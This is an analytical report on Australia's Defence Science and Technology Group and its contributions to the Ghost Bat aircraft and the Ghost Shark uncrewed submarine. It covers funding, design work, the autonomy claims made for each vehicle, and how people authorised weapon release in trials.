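# DSTG's role in Australia's Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark: autonomy, human control and ethical AI

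## DSTG and the two vehicles

The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) is the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence. It has contributed to two uncrewed military vehicles that Australia is now moving from prototype to fleet. The MQ-28A Ghost Bat is an aircraft from Boeing Defence Australia, and Ghost Shark is a submarine from Anduril Australia. In both, software does much of the work a crew would otherwise do, and both can carry weapons. This raises the question of how much the software decides and who is accountable for what it does. The Department and the Australian Defence Force, together usually called Defence, have published commitments on the ethical use of artificial intelligence that are relevant to both vehicles.

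### DSTG's place in Defence

DSTG describes its role as delivering "scientific advice and solutions" to Defence and the national security community. According to the Australian government directory entry *Defence Science and Technology Group*, it also serves the government itself and coordinates scientific support to national security across all departments. The Chief Defence Scientist heads DSTG and, according to DSTG's *Our leadership*, answers to the Minister for Defence through the Secretary, the Department's top civil servant.

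DSTG has 2,221 staff at eight sites, about a quarter of them with doctorates, according to its two-page overview, *Defence Science and Technology Group* (2024). Several of its divisions cover subjects relevant to uncrewed vehicles. Platforms covers robotics and autonomous systems, Information Sciences covers autonomy and computing, and Human and Decision Sciences has "human control" in its remit. These remits do not show which staff worked on either vehicle.

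DSTG's job is to research and advise. Other parts of Defence choose and buy the equipment, and the Navy and the Air Force use it. The Australian Department of Defence's *Rebuilding Defence Capability* (2026) sets out a new division of labour, which took effect in stages from 1 July 2026. The Vice Chief of the Defence Force develops proposals for new equipment and takes them to government. Once government approves a project, a delivery organisation acquires the equipment and arranges its upkeep. The chiefs of the Navy, Army and Air Force bring it into service and operate it.

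For most of the history of both vehicles, the buyer was the Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group. On 1 July 2026 the government merged it with the groups responsible for guided weapons and naval shipbuilding to form the Defence Delivery Group, which becomes a separate agency under the National Armaments Director on 1 July 2027. Nadine Williams is the interim director, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Rebuilding Defence capability to keep Australians safe* (2026). The change moves responsibility for delivering equipment from the Secretary and the Chief of the Defence Force to the new director, who answers directly to ministers.

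DSTG is not named in any of the new system's four main roles: sponsor, lead deliverer, supporting deliverer and operator. The reform plan does promise to bring in scientific advice early, "to shape requirements", so DSTG seems likely to act mostly as an adviser or supporting deliverer. But research and procurement have not always been so separate, since DSTG was a party to the first Ghost Shark contract.

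The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA) is easily confused with DSTG, which it was part of for a time. The government set ASCA up in 2023 to turn promising research into usable equipment quickly. DSTG's 2024 overview shows it as a branch alongside the research divisions. In 2025 the government moved it to the Vice Chief's group so that operational needs would directly inform its investments, according to InnovationAus' *ASCA head Emily Hilder exits in operational shakeup*. AIDN, an association of defence companies, also reported the move and the appointment of an Army officer, Brigadier Meggitt, to replace Hilder, a professor. Official statements from 2024 that credit ASCA therefore refer to a part of DSTG, while those from 2026 refer to a separate organisation under a military chain of command.

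### Ghost Bat

Ghost Bat is a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft that works with crewed ones and takes over some of their tasks. Boeing Defence Australia designs and manufactures it, and the Royal Australian Air Force is to operate it. In an article on a 2025 exercise, the Australian Department of Defence (2025) described its work as the "mission roles and responsibilities typical of fighter aircraft" and called it the first military aircraft designed in Australia in more than 50 years. Crews can fit it with different sensors, and it can carry missiles. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), the Chief of Air Force, Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, said it would add numbers, or "combat mass", and make crewed aircraft more lethal and more likely to survive. Pat Conroy, the Minister for Defence Industry, said the target price was a tenth of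 that of a crewed combat aircraft.

The programme began as Loyal Wingman, which was also the general term for such aircraft until "collaborative combat aircraft" replaced it. Airforce Technology's *Loyal Wingman Unmanned Aircraft System, Australia* still uses the old name and describes the project as a Boeing Australia development in collaboration with the Air Force. The aircraft first flew in 2021. Defence paid for eight initial aircraft, now known as Block 1, to test them and work out how they might fit into an air force. In February 2024 it ordered three of an improved version, Block 2.

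The largest commitment came on 9 December 2025, the day after a Ghost Bat first destroyed a target with a live missile. Ministers announced about A$1.4 billion to turn the aircraft into an operational asset, with contracts for six more Block 2 aircraft and a prototype of a further version, Block 3 (Australian Department of Defence, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat*, 2025). Conroy said the government intended Ghost Bat to enter Air Force service. Arthur valued the order for the seven aircraft at A$754 million (*Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*, 2026). Conroy said the funding also covers new sensors, command-and-control systems and ground infrastructure.

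Arthur reported that the Air Force was on a path to ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028. This figure evidently combines the three Block 2 aircraft of 2024 with the seven ordered in 2025, and excludes the eight Block 1 test aircraft. It may be slightly generous, since ministers described only the Block 2 aircraft as operational and called the Block 3 aircraft a prototype. Conroy spoke of a "vision" of at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, but he gave no date and was referring to uncrewed aircraft in general. At that ratio, ten Ghost Bats could accompany three fighters.

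In December 2026 the aircraft is still in development and testing and has yet to reach squadron service. Conroy had said that the first Block 2 would be finished by the end of the year. Arthur reported that it was in ground tests in February, with a first flight due soon, and that a new factory at Toowoomba in Queensland would start work in 2027. The latest milestone is a bombing trial, which Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reported on 1 December. Boeing staff controlled the aircraft in that trial, and Amy List, the head of Boeing Defence Australia, spoke of its "potential to provide operational value".

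### Ghost Shark

Ghost Shark is an extra-large autonomous undersea vehicle, an uncrewed submarine that can carry substantial payloads on long missions. Its purpose is "intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). Anduril Australia, a subsidiary of the American company Anduril Industries, builds it for the Royal Australian Navy. Rear Admiral Peter Quinn, then the Navy's head of capability, told the Australian Department of Defence (2022) that vessels of this class are typically 10 to 30 metres long and can stay at sea undetected for very long periods. Ghost Shark fits in a standard shipping container, according to Conroy (2026) in *Australian Defence Magazine Congress 2026*, so it must be near the short end of that range.

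Ministers regularly call Ghost Shark Australian-designed, but Cowan, in *Anduril Australia set to deliver first Ghost Shark AUV*, describes it as based on Anduril's Dive-XL. At the ceremony where officials revealed the name, they displayed the Dive-LD, a smaller American-made submarine that served as a testbed. An Australian team may well have done a great deal of design on top of an existing product line, but the label "Australian-designed" doesn't show which parts came from Anduril, the Navy or DSTG.

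The Ghost Shark programme began in May 2022, when Anduril signed a contract with the Navy and DSTG to co-develop three prototypes over three years, according to Breaking Defense's *First Ghost Shark extra large AUV delivered to Australian Navy* (2025). The partners shared the cost, and the government's share initially came from the Next Generation Technologies Fund, a Defence fund for early research. Officials announced the vehicle's name in December 2022. The first prototype arrived in April 2024, by which time ASCA was running the effort to speed up the programme, according to ASCA's *Ghost Shark Mission Zero*. The Chief Defence Scientist, Tanya Monro, appeared at a press event that month with the commander of the fleet, the head of Anduril Australia and Conroy, according to the Australian Department of Defence's transcript, *National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program,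 Ghost Shark* (2024). In August 2024, before anyone had ordered a fleet, Defence announced a further co-investment of A$20.1 million with Anduril to prepare for production.

The fleet order followed on 10 September 2025. The five-year, A$1.7 billion contract covers delivery, maintenance and continued development. The government has not disclosed how many vehicles it will buy. Richard Marles, the Minister for Defence, would promise only "dozens", according to The Nightly's *Ghost Shark subs*. Dividing the contract's value by a guessed number of vehicles would give a poor estimate of the unit price, because an unknown share of the money is for maintenance and development.

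Deliveries are harder to confirm than the contract. At the opening of Anduril's Sydney factory on 31 October 2025, Conroy (2025), in *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening*, said that the first production vehicle had left the assembly line, was being tested and would reach the Navy in January 2026. A headline in Breaking Defense already described the vehicle as "delivered". In his speech of 18 February 2026, a few weeks after the target date, Conroy praised the programme's speed and mentioned the first production order but did not mention a handover.

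The best evidence of the current position is a ministerial statement of 19 October 2026, reproduced in full in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Luck, 2026). In it, Conroy said that the factory was producing Ghost Sharks "at an increasing rate" and that they were going to the Navy. Taken at face value, this means the Navy has received several production vehicles as well as the three prototypes. The statement gives no count and no date for the first handover, and it leaves unclear whether the Navy has declared any of the vehicles ready for operations.

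### Human control and legal review

People discussing autonomy in weapons often distinguish between having a human in the loop and having a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A machine with a human on the loop can act without approval, but a person supervises and can stop it.

Both phrases describe control over a particular action, so it makes little sense to apply either to a whole vehicle. In the Ghost Bat bombing trial, according to Australian Defence Magazine, the aircraft took off and manoeuvred into position autonomously, but released its bomb only after a Boeing operator at a ground station authorised the attack. A person was in the loop for the weapon release, but the report does not establish that anyone approved each turn the aircraft made beforehand. A claim that humans are "in control" can mean that they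 approve the weapon release or that they approve each manoeuvre as well.

An Article 36 review is a legal check on a new weapon, required by Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which Australia is a party. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state does the review itself, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result.

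### Why outsiders know so little

Some of the secrecy is ordinary military secrecy. An undersea vehicle that depends on stealth loses some of its value if an adversary learns its range, its routes or how many there are. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, called officials "furtive" about how they intend to use Ghost Shark. They showed some of its payloads in public only in October 2026, more than four years into the programme. Shephard Media's *Anduril Australia shows first Ghost Shark for RAN at factory opening* noted that journalists at the event were asked not to name the factory's location.

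The government also wants the two vehicles to keep adversaries uncertain. Conroy said an adversary who sees a Ghost Bat "won't be sure" whether it is there to watch or to fight. He also said that any shipping container on any Australian wharf might hold a Ghost Shark, and called that a powerful deterrent. This gives the government a reason to withhold even details whose release would do little direct harm.

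The companies also keep some details confidential for commercial reasons. Glen Ferguson, who runs Boeing's MQ-28 programme, would not discuss three or four of the sensor packages the company had tried on the aircraft, and List declined to say how long one takes to build. Both companies hope to export.

Most public information therefore comes from ministers defending the spending or companies selling a product. These sources are fairly reliable on whether a contract exists and what its price is, which Parliament and auditors can check. They are less reliable on performance and even less so on human control. To test a claim that a person can stop a submerged Ghost Shark, an outsider would need to see its software, operating rules and trial records.

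## What DSTG contributed to each vehicle

Officials usually describe DSTG's part in both vehicles as a collaboration or a partnership. Those words could mean that DSTG paid some of the bills or that its software steers the submarine, so it helps to separate five kinds of contribution:

- Money: DSTG pays for some of the work, whoever does it.
- Joint design: DSTG staff help decide what the vehicle must do or how its makers should build it.
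- Technology supplied: something DSTG created, such as software or a sensor, goes into the vehicle.
- Help with trials: DSTG's staff or laboratories test the vehicle, or help others to test it.
- General research: DSTG works on a relevant subject, and the programme may or may not use the results.

Supplying technology matters most for accountability, because DSTG would then have to answer for how its own component behaves. *Innovators & Aviators* (Swanton and Stimson, 2022), a history of DSTG's work for the Air Force, gives a clear example. For the visit of an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2001, radar scientists from DSTG (then under an earlier name) added radar modes for watching wide areas of ocean and classifying targets in a single pass. Few public statements about Ghost Shark or Ghost Bat are as precise about who made what and what it was for.

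### Who paid for Ghost Shark

In May 2022 Anduril and the government were negotiating a co-funded programme worth US$100 million (about A$140 million at the time), according to Naval News' *Anduril and Australian Navy to Partner on XLUUV*. The contract for the three prototypes was eventually valued at about A$140 million. Defence and Anduril contributed equally, according to The Strategist's *Can Defence replicate its Ghost Shark success?* (2023). In April 2024 Conroy said at an Australian Department of Defence press event that each side had contributed more than A$70 million.

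Monro said at the same event that Defence prefers this model where a company can afford it, because a company with "skin in the game" shares Defence's objectives and gains by moving quickly. Conroy said Anduril's money had made the project easy to approve. The contract also left many decisions for later. The Strategist reported that staff from Defence and Anduril supported a steering group, a project management committee and several working groups, which could change the work plan during the project. DSTG was a party to the contract and presumably had people in some of these groups, which would have given it a continuing say in the design.

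The Australian Department of Defence (2022) said the Next Generation Technologies Fund made the collaboration possible. In April 2024 ministers announced that the project would move to ASCA as "Mission Zero", the first under a new funding model. That model requires each ASCA mission to have an identified route from innovation into service, according to Defence Ministers' *First Autonomous Undersea Vehicle ‘Ghost Shark’ Prototype Ready* (2024). Conroy complained that Defence had for too long funded good ideas with no path to production. The announcements do not show how much of the government's share came from the old fund and how much from ASCA.

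The published figures do not identify any contribution from DSTG's own research budget. EX2's *First Ghost Shark XL-AUV prototype unveiled* lists DSTG among the partners funding the A$140 million, but ministers attribute the government's share to Defence as a whole. DSTG may have administered some of the money, because ASCA was one of its branches in 2024.

Most of the funding totals are consistent. In August 2024 the government added A$20.1 million, which Anduril slightly more than matched. Defence Ministers' *Albanese Government to accelerate production readiness of Ghost Shark program* (2024) puts Defence's investment to date at A$90.1 million, made up of A$70 million for the prototypes and the new A$20.1 million. Janes also gives A$70 million as each side's earlier investment, and ASCA describes the A$20.1 million as an addition to the A$140 million "jointly contributed".

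The exception is the September 2025 announcement of the fleet order, in which the Australian Department of Defence put the government's own investment since 2022 at approximately A$140 million, about A$50 million more than thirteen months earlier. The government may well have spent more in the meantime, since the later figure covers payloads and production facilities as well as the vehicle. But the figure may also be the joint total, mistaken for the government's share, because on the same day Anduril (2025) gave A$140 million as the value of the whole co-development contract. The published accounts do not show which explanation is right, and A$90.1 million is the last government figure that agrees with the others.

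### DSTG's work on Ghost Shark

There is fairly good evidence that Ghost Shark was jointly designed. DSTG's *Partnership to develop stealthy capability* (2022) announced the project and a plan for defence scientists, Navy personnel and Anduril's robotics specialists to produce the prototypes together. By August 2024 ministers were saying the three organisations had "co-designed" them. Janes instead describes Anduril as the designer and the Navy and DSTG as collaborators. Neither description shows which parts of the design were DSTG's.

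According to The Strategist, DSTG's scientists and engineers worked alongside Anduril's technicians on Ghost Shark, which sped up design, modelling and testing. This is the most practical description of DSTG's contribution and the best evidence that it helped with the vehicle's trials, although the article does not identify any particular test.

Monro went further in April 2024, when she said that DSTG was contributing "its own pathfinding technologies", as well as design and development expertise for "key systems and payloads". Naval News' *Anduril’s Ghost Shark XLAUV Debuts in Australia* reproduced the Anduril press release that quoted her. She thus claimed that DSTG was both supplying technology and sharing in the design work.

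Monro's word "pathfinding" is ambiguous. In computing it means working out a route, so she could have meant that DSTG wrote part of Ghost Shark's navigation software. But defence officials also use "pathfinder" for a project that goes first and shows others the way, as when the Royal Australian Air Force calls Ghost Bat a pathfinder for integrating autonomous systems and artificial intelligence. Monro more likely meant pioneering technologies in general, because she was speaking broadly about the vehicle's "powerful capability". On either reading, she claimed that some of DSTG's own technology is going into Ghost Shark, without identifying it.

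In August 2024 Monro said that DSTG had contributed "project management and trusted autonomy skills". Trusted autonomy is the study of how to make autonomous machines reliable and understandable enough for people to depend on them. Someone with those skills could write control software, but could equally advise on Anduril's software or test it. Monro's statement therefore belongs under joint design and is not evidence that DSTG built the submarine's autonomy.

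DSTG gave no more specific account of its contribution when the government ordered the fleet. In *Fleet of Ghost Sharks set to patrol our waters* (2025), DSTG describes its role as providing "expertise". The notice also repeats, almost word for word, a remark about faster co-development that Monro made in December 2022.

Ministers describe DSTG's work as continuing only on payloads. According to the October 2026 ministerial statement that Luck reproduced, the Navy, DSTG, ASCA and industry are together designing payloads, including supply caches, sea mines and uncrewed aircraft, and the systems that support them. Luck added that the aircraft belong to Anduril's Altius family, so DSTG is unlikely to be designing the aircraft themselves. The statement also covers two other uncrewed vessels, Speartooth and Bluebottle, and DSTG may have done more for those than for Ghost Shark.

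Anduril describes the partnership mostly as a way of learning what its customer needed. David Goodrich, the head of Anduril Australia, said in 2023 that working with DSTG and the Navy had produced outcomes the company could not have achieved alone. In Defence Ministers' *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025), he said that the partnership with DSTG, the Navy and ASCA had helped Anduril understand which missions were valuable to Australia. That is a contribution to design, since a vehicle's missions determine much of what its makers build. But it is different from supplying technology, and Goodrich did not credit DSTG with any component.

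Anduril has reasons to give its customer generous credit, but also to present Ghost Shark as its own product, because it hopes to export the vehicle and sell a commercial version. When Anduril won the fleet contract, Goodrich thanked the partners for co-development and co-investment but said that the success belonged to "the Anduril Australia team".

### DSTG's work on Ghost Bat

The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described the Ghost Bat missile trial of December 2025 as a joint effort by Boeing, the Air Force, the Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group and DSTG. The United States Navy and Air Force and the missile's maker, Raytheon, were among the organisations that supported it. Defence did not explain what DSTG did. DSTG uses a wind tunnel to study whether weapons will separate safely from fighter aircraft, so it may have done similar work for Ghost Bat, but this is a guess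 based on its facilities.

Swanton and Stimson give much more detail about the years before the first flight. In 2017 DSTG tested scale models of the aircraft in two wind tunnels at Fishermans Bend in Melbourne, one for low speeds and one for speeds near the speed of sound. Boeing's project used the data to design the aircraft for stability and to tune its control system. DSTG also shook the real airframe on the ground to measure its natural vibration frequencies and how quickly the vibrations die away. Test crews need those measurements before they gradually take a new aircraft to higher speeds, because air flowing over a wing can amplify its vibrations until the wing breaks.

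DSTG also investigated shimmy, a rapid side-to-side wobble that can affect the nose wheel as an aircraft rolls along a runway. It used mechanical testing machines, and the work led to a slight redesign. Swanton and Stimson say DSTG also had a "key role" in characterising and selecting the airframe's coatings.

The wind-tunnel data, nose wheel and coatings count as joint design because they affected how Boeing built the aircraft. The vibration tests count as help with trials. The only funding detail Swanton and Stimson report is that Defence and Boeing Defence Australia shared the project's cost.

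Swanton and Stimson say in one short sentence that DSTG helped with "mission planning software for the autopilot", which is the contribution closest to autonomy. People generally use such software to prepare a flight that the autopilot then carries out. Swanton and Stimson do not explain who wrote the software, how much DSTG helped or whether the current aircraft uses it. This is too little evidence to infer that DSTG contributed to the software that makes decisions in flight.

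Defence published *Innovators & Aviators* to celebrate the Air Force's centenary, so Swanton and Stimson had every reason to show DSTG at its best. But their small claims about a nose wheel are believable, because anyone exaggerating DSTG's role would have chosen something more impressive. They also warn that they could include only unclassified material, so DSTG may have done more on autonomy than they describe.

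Some of DSTG's older research may also have helped Ghost Bat. In the missile trial, Ghost Bat flew as wingman to an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft that DSTG has worked on since the 1990s. DSTG built a laboratory version of the Wedgetail's mission system, advised on its data links and posted 21 staff to the project's American offices between 2000 and 2012. That knowledge would be useful to anyone pairing a Wedgetail with an uncrewed aircraft, but Swanton and Stimson do not connect it with Ghost Bat, so it counts only as general research.

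### Who supplied Ghost Bat's autonomy

Companies have a much clearer claim than DSTG to credit for Ghost Bat's autonomy. BAE Systems Australia supplies the vehicle management system and parts of the ground control station from which people monitor and control the aircraft, according to BAE Systems' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat*. Broadly, a vehicle management system keeps the aircraft stable and on course without a pilot on board. BAE has worked on the programme since 2017 and signed a ten-year agreement with Boeing in 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Ghost Bat gets autonomy backbone from BAE Systems*.

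Mission software determines where the aircraft should go and how it should respond to what its sensors detect, which is a different task from flying it. BAE does not claim to supply this software, so Boeing, as the aircraft's designer, presumably does.

Boeing has researched such functions. Shephard Media's *Boeing Australia teams with DCRC for AI* describes the company's project with Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre that Defence funded and has since disbanded. Boeing planned to study how an uncrewed vehicle could plan its route, locate and identify objects, and change its behaviour in response. It hoped onboard machine learning would help such vehicles interpret and react to threats. University partners and RF Designs, a Brisbane supplier, were to help Boeing test the results on autonomous jets.

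This research was arguably partly DSTG's. Monro said DSTG had expertise in trusted autonomy, and DSTG listed in its news an announcement of A$50 million for industry and Defence to work on it together. The centre existed to turn such research into technology for the Australian Defence Force. If DSTG's scientists helped choose or supervise the projects, they could have shaped Boeing's work without writing any of the code.

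The case against crediting DSTG with this project is stronger. The centre's research was "industry-led", and the people Shephard Media names as doing the project came from Boeing, universities and a private supplier. Defence funding doesn't make their work DSTG's, just as the government's half of the Ghost Shark contract doesn't make Anduril's engineering DSTG's. If the object identification later proved unreliable, Boeing would presumably hold the code and the test results. The article does not mention Ghost Bat, although Boeing may well have hoped to use the results there. On this evidence, Defence paid for general research that might have reached Ghost Bat.

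### How specific the two records are

| Contribution | Ghost Shark | Ghost Bat |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About A$70 million from Defence for the prototypes; no separate DSTG share | Defence and Boeing shared the cost; no separate DSTG share |
| Joint design | Prototypes and payloads; project management and trusted autonomy skills | Wind-tunnel data, nose wheel, coatings; some help with mission-planning software |
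| Technology supplied | "Pathfinding technologies", not identified | None stated |
| Help with trials | Testing alongside Anduril's technicians | Ground vibration tests; unexplained part in the 2025 missile trial |
| General research | DSTG's wider work on autonomy, with no stated link | Wedgetail research, with no stated link |

DSTG's formal position is clearer for Ghost Shark, where it signed the contract and its chief, Monro, claimed a part in the vehicle's autonomy. But she did not identify a specific system, so an outsider could not check her claims even with access to the submarine. The record for Ghost Bat describes particular tasks and their purposes, but nearly all of them concern the airframe. Almost all of this detail comes from one book, *Innovators & Aviators*, and other public sources do little more than list DSTG as a partner.

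## How much autonomy and human control is claimed

Ministers and manufacturers call both vehicles autonomous, but that word can answer any of three questions:

- Can the vehicle move by itself, without anyone steering it?
- Can it choose how to carry out a task that a person has given it?
- Can it select a target and attack it without a person's approval?

A vehicle that is autonomous in one function may not be autonomous in others. For example, a submarine could cross an ocean unaided and still be unable to fire a weapon without permission. Most of the public evidence about Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark is about movement, while people worry mostly about autonomous weapons attacking without approval.

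### The Army's four levels

The Australian Army has a scale of four levels for robotic and autonomous systems. RAND Australia, a research organisation, described the scale to a parliamentary inquiry, and Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* summarises its evidence:

- Remote operated: the summary gives no definition, but presumably a person drives or flies the machine from a distance.
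- Automatic: a human remains in the loop.
- Autonomic: a human supervises the machine or gives it tasks.
- Autonomous: a human starts the decision loop, and the system then acts independently.

RAND said the United States, China and the United Kingdom use similar definitions, but that each "differs to some legally significant degree". Boeing and Anduril are American companies, so their use of "autonomous" may not match the Army's.

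The scale, like the loop terms, works best when applied to one function at a time. An aircraft that plans its own route but must wait for permission to fire would be autonomous in flight and automatic in its use of weapons. Even the highest level involves a human decision, although a person may make it long before the machine acts.

The Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* defines autonomous systems more strictly, as intelligent machines that can operate without human intervention. It defines uncrewed systems as remotely pilotable vehicles under full human control, and notes that witnesses often used the two terms interchangeably. Ghost Bat fits neither definition well, because it does much of its own flying but a person is in charge of it.

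### How officials describe Ghost Bat

The government's 2024 investment programme gives Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark as examples of "highly advanced, extremely capable autonomous systems". *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (Defence Ministers, 2025) also calls Ghost Bat an "autonomous aircraft".

Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, the Air Force's head of capability, was more careful when he gave evidence to Parliament on 19 November 2025. He said that Ghost Bat had flown about 170 hours in more than 100 flights and had proved that it could "move autonomously under control". He called the aircraft "semi-autonomous" and said "we always have a person in control of it". That person could control it remotely from a ground station or another aircraft, according to the Parliament of Australia report, which quotes his evidence with omissions.

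Hogan's description deserves more weight than the ministerial label because he was explaining to a committee how the Air Force operates the aircraft. The Army's levels do not include "semi-autonomous". The closest is "autonomic", where a person supervises the machine or gives it tasks. Hogan's word "always" could describe how the Air Force had flown Ghost Bat so far, or it could mean a permanent rule. He was speaking before the aircraft had fired a missile.

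Joyce, a member of the Australian Defence Force, also called Ghost Bat semi-autonomous in *Beyond the Buzzwords*, a December 2025 article on an Air Force website. Joyce described the aircraft as a human-on-the-loop system that cannot yet make lethal decisions independently, and expected fully autonomous combat aircraft only in the 2040s.

Joyce also distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system follows rules that people wrote in advance, while an autonomous one works out for itself how to reach a goal. Joyce argues that by this standard, even most of the impressive systems now flying are highly automated, not autonomous. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind they are seeing, because an aircraft following a well-written script may fly the same path as one making its own plan.

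### One operator, two aircraft: June 2025

In a trial announced in June 2025, a single operator aboard a Wedgetail in flight took control of two Ghost Bats for a mission against an airborne target. Boeing (2025) said the operator also controlled a third, "digital" aircraft, which presumably existed only in simulation.

Neither Boeing nor the minister explained how the operator controlled the aircraft. The operator might have steered each one, or given each a task and left the flying to software. The second is much more likely, since one person could hardly fly three aircraft by hand at once. According to Janes, Conroy later said the operator had sent the two real aircraft "on their missions". The trial is therefore good evidence that Ghost Bat can fly itself, and some evidence that it can choose how to carry out a task.

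Janes also reported that the 2025 trials were meant to assess whether autonomous behaviours could help with the first four steps of air combat: find, fix, track and target. Targeting might include choosing what to attack, but Janes did not say how much of this the software would do. Boeing said in September that the "engage and assess" phases were still to come, so the trials did not test permission to fire. No account identifies who would have authorised the use of a weapon.

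Boeing also said that it developed "the software" jointly with DSTG and the US Air Force's research laboratories. It probably meant the software that let the Wedgetail's operator control the Ghost Bats, since that was the subject of the announcement. If so, DSTG helped develop technology that a person uses to control the aircraft, as well as working on the airframe. This is the most direct public link between DSTG and human control of Ghost Bat, but Boeing did not say which parts of the software DSTG wrote.

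### The missile trial: December 2025

The fullest public account of who authorised the use of a weapon is of the missile trial on 8 December 2025. A Ghost Bat, a Wedgetail and a crewed Super Hornet fighter took off from separate locations. According to Boeing (2025), an operator aboard the Wedgetail then took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat and was responsible for safety and for overseeing the engagement. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and the three aircraft shared the data. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, received authorisation from the Wedgetail and fired.

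According to the Australian Department of Defence, Chappell gave a similar account the next day, saying that the Wedgetail's custodian had provided "the command authorities" for the Ghost Bat to engage and fire. The Air Force and the manufacturer therefore agree that a person approved the shot. DSTG was a partner in the trial but has no stated role in that decision.

A crewed fighter identified the target, and a person aboard another crewed aircraft authorised the attack. Boeing's term for the event, "autonomous weapon engagement", is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that the Ghost Bat chose a target and attacked it unaided. On the Army's scale, the weapon release was automatic, because a human remained in the loop. The Ghost Bat's change of position was probably at least autonomic, but Boeing did not say whether the operator told it where to go.

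This is compatible with Joyce's description of a human on the loop, if Joyce meant the flying and not the weapon release.

The accounts leave out several details that would matter in combat, including whether the custodian needed permission from someone more senior and whether the custodian could call off the attack after approving it. They also omit whether the software made it impossible for the Ghost Bat to fire without authorisation. If only a procedure prevented this, the safeguard would depend on people following it and on the software never issuing the command by mistake.

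### The bombing trial: December 2026

In the bombing trial reported on 1 December 2026, the aircraft did more of the mission by itself, though a Boeing operator still had to authorise the attack. Australian Defence Magazine reported that the aircraft reduced its exposure to simulated threats as it moved into position to release the bomb. *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that it also landed autonomously.

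The choice of position is the best public evidence that Ghost Bat can decide how to carry out a task. But Boeing has not published enough to show whether the aircraft worked out the position in flight or followed a plan engineers had prepared. Newdick and Rogoway noted that the company had not disclosed the test date or the type of target, and that its video showed staff loading an inert bomb.

Colin Miller, who runs Boeing's advanced research division, said the test showed that autonomous aircraft could adapt quickly "while keeping humans firmly in control". The evidence supports him on the weapon release but is less clear on the choice of target. The aircraft attacked a "designated" target, which someone had presumably chosen beforehand because this was a test range, but none of the accounts identifies that person.

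The trial is also weak evidence about who would authorise an attack in war and under what rules. It shows that the aircraft can wait for approval, but the person who gave it worked for the manufacturer. In service, approval would presumably come from a member of the Australian Defence Force.

Approval also gives a person less control if they have little time or information. RAND told the first parliamentary inquiry that people tend to trust familiar technology over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. The Australian Human Rights Commission argued at the same inquiry for an "informed human in the loop" who scrutinises what the system proposes. In the missile trial, the Wedgetail's operator relied at least partly on another aircraft's sensors, as commanders often do. No public account describes a test in which the system offered an operator a wrong target to see whether the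 operator would refuse it. Such a test would be more useful as operators supervise more aircraft each.

### Anduril's claims for Ghost Shark

Anduril's main claims about Ghost Shark's autonomy concern Lattice, the company's AI software for command and control. At a briefing in April 2024, Shane Arnott, a senior engineering executive at Anduril, said that Lattice and the submarine's large payload bay would enable "autonomy controlling autonomy". Defense Daily reported that Ghost Shark would act as a "mothership" for other autonomous systems. Arnott would not discuss particular missions.

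That August, an Anduril spokesperson similarly promised "ground-breaking collaborative autonomy capabilities" through Lattice and said existing undersea vehicles had nothing so sophisticated, according to Naval News' *Australia and Anduril jointly invest to promote Ghost Shark production*. In September 2025, Goodrich said Ghost Shark would keep evolving, with "new weapons, smarter autonomy", The Strategist's *Sharks for filling the moat* reported. The next month, Conroy called the vehicle the "crown jewels of autonomy" at a press conference, according to a transcript from Defence Ministers.

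These claims are mostly about what Ghost Shark will do, and none comes with a public account of a trial as detailed as those for Ghost Bat. Conroy said at the same press conference that a Ghost Shark had worked with British and American equipment in an exercise, but he did not say what it had done by itself.

Ghost Shark can probably move by itself. Anduril says it can stay at sea for months, and Mark Hammond, then Chief of Navy, said it could operate undetected underwater for long periods. A person could not steer it continuously for that long, so its navigation probably belongs at one of the Army's top two autonomy levels, depending on how often someone supervises it. Anduril's statements also suggest that Ghost Shark will choose how to carry out some tasks, but they do not specify whether it could attack without approval.

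"Autonomy controlling autonomy" also raises a problem that the Army's scale does not cover, because the scale describes a person and a machine. If Ghost Shark directs smaller vehicles, it comes between the operator and the vehicle that acts. An operator could supervise the submarine closely and still know little about the instructions it gives the smaller vehicles.

### The payloads disclosed in October 2026

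On 19 October 2026 the government publicly showed payloads that Ghost Shark might carry. According to the ministerial statement, the modular design would let the Navy choose payloads for each mission. The statement linked the supply caches, sea mines and uncrewed aircraft to seabed operations, "sea denial" and the protection of undersea infrastructure. Some of the payloads were to take part in an exercise near San Diego that week, as Luck also reported.

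Arthur described the aircraft more specifically, as a swarm of loitering munitions, which are uncrewed aircraft that can wait in an area before attacking a target and destroying themselves. The ministerial term "uncrewed aerial vehicles" also covers aircraft that only watch, so it does not specify whether the aircraft can attack, which matters for human control.

The three payloads require different decisions. Leaving supplies on the seabed involves no attack, but a person still has to decide where to put them. A person can approve laying a mine, but it may explode much later, when a ship passes and nobody is there to approve the detonation. A loitering munition can be launched before anyone has chosen a target, so a person must either choose one during the flight or decide beforehand what it may attack.

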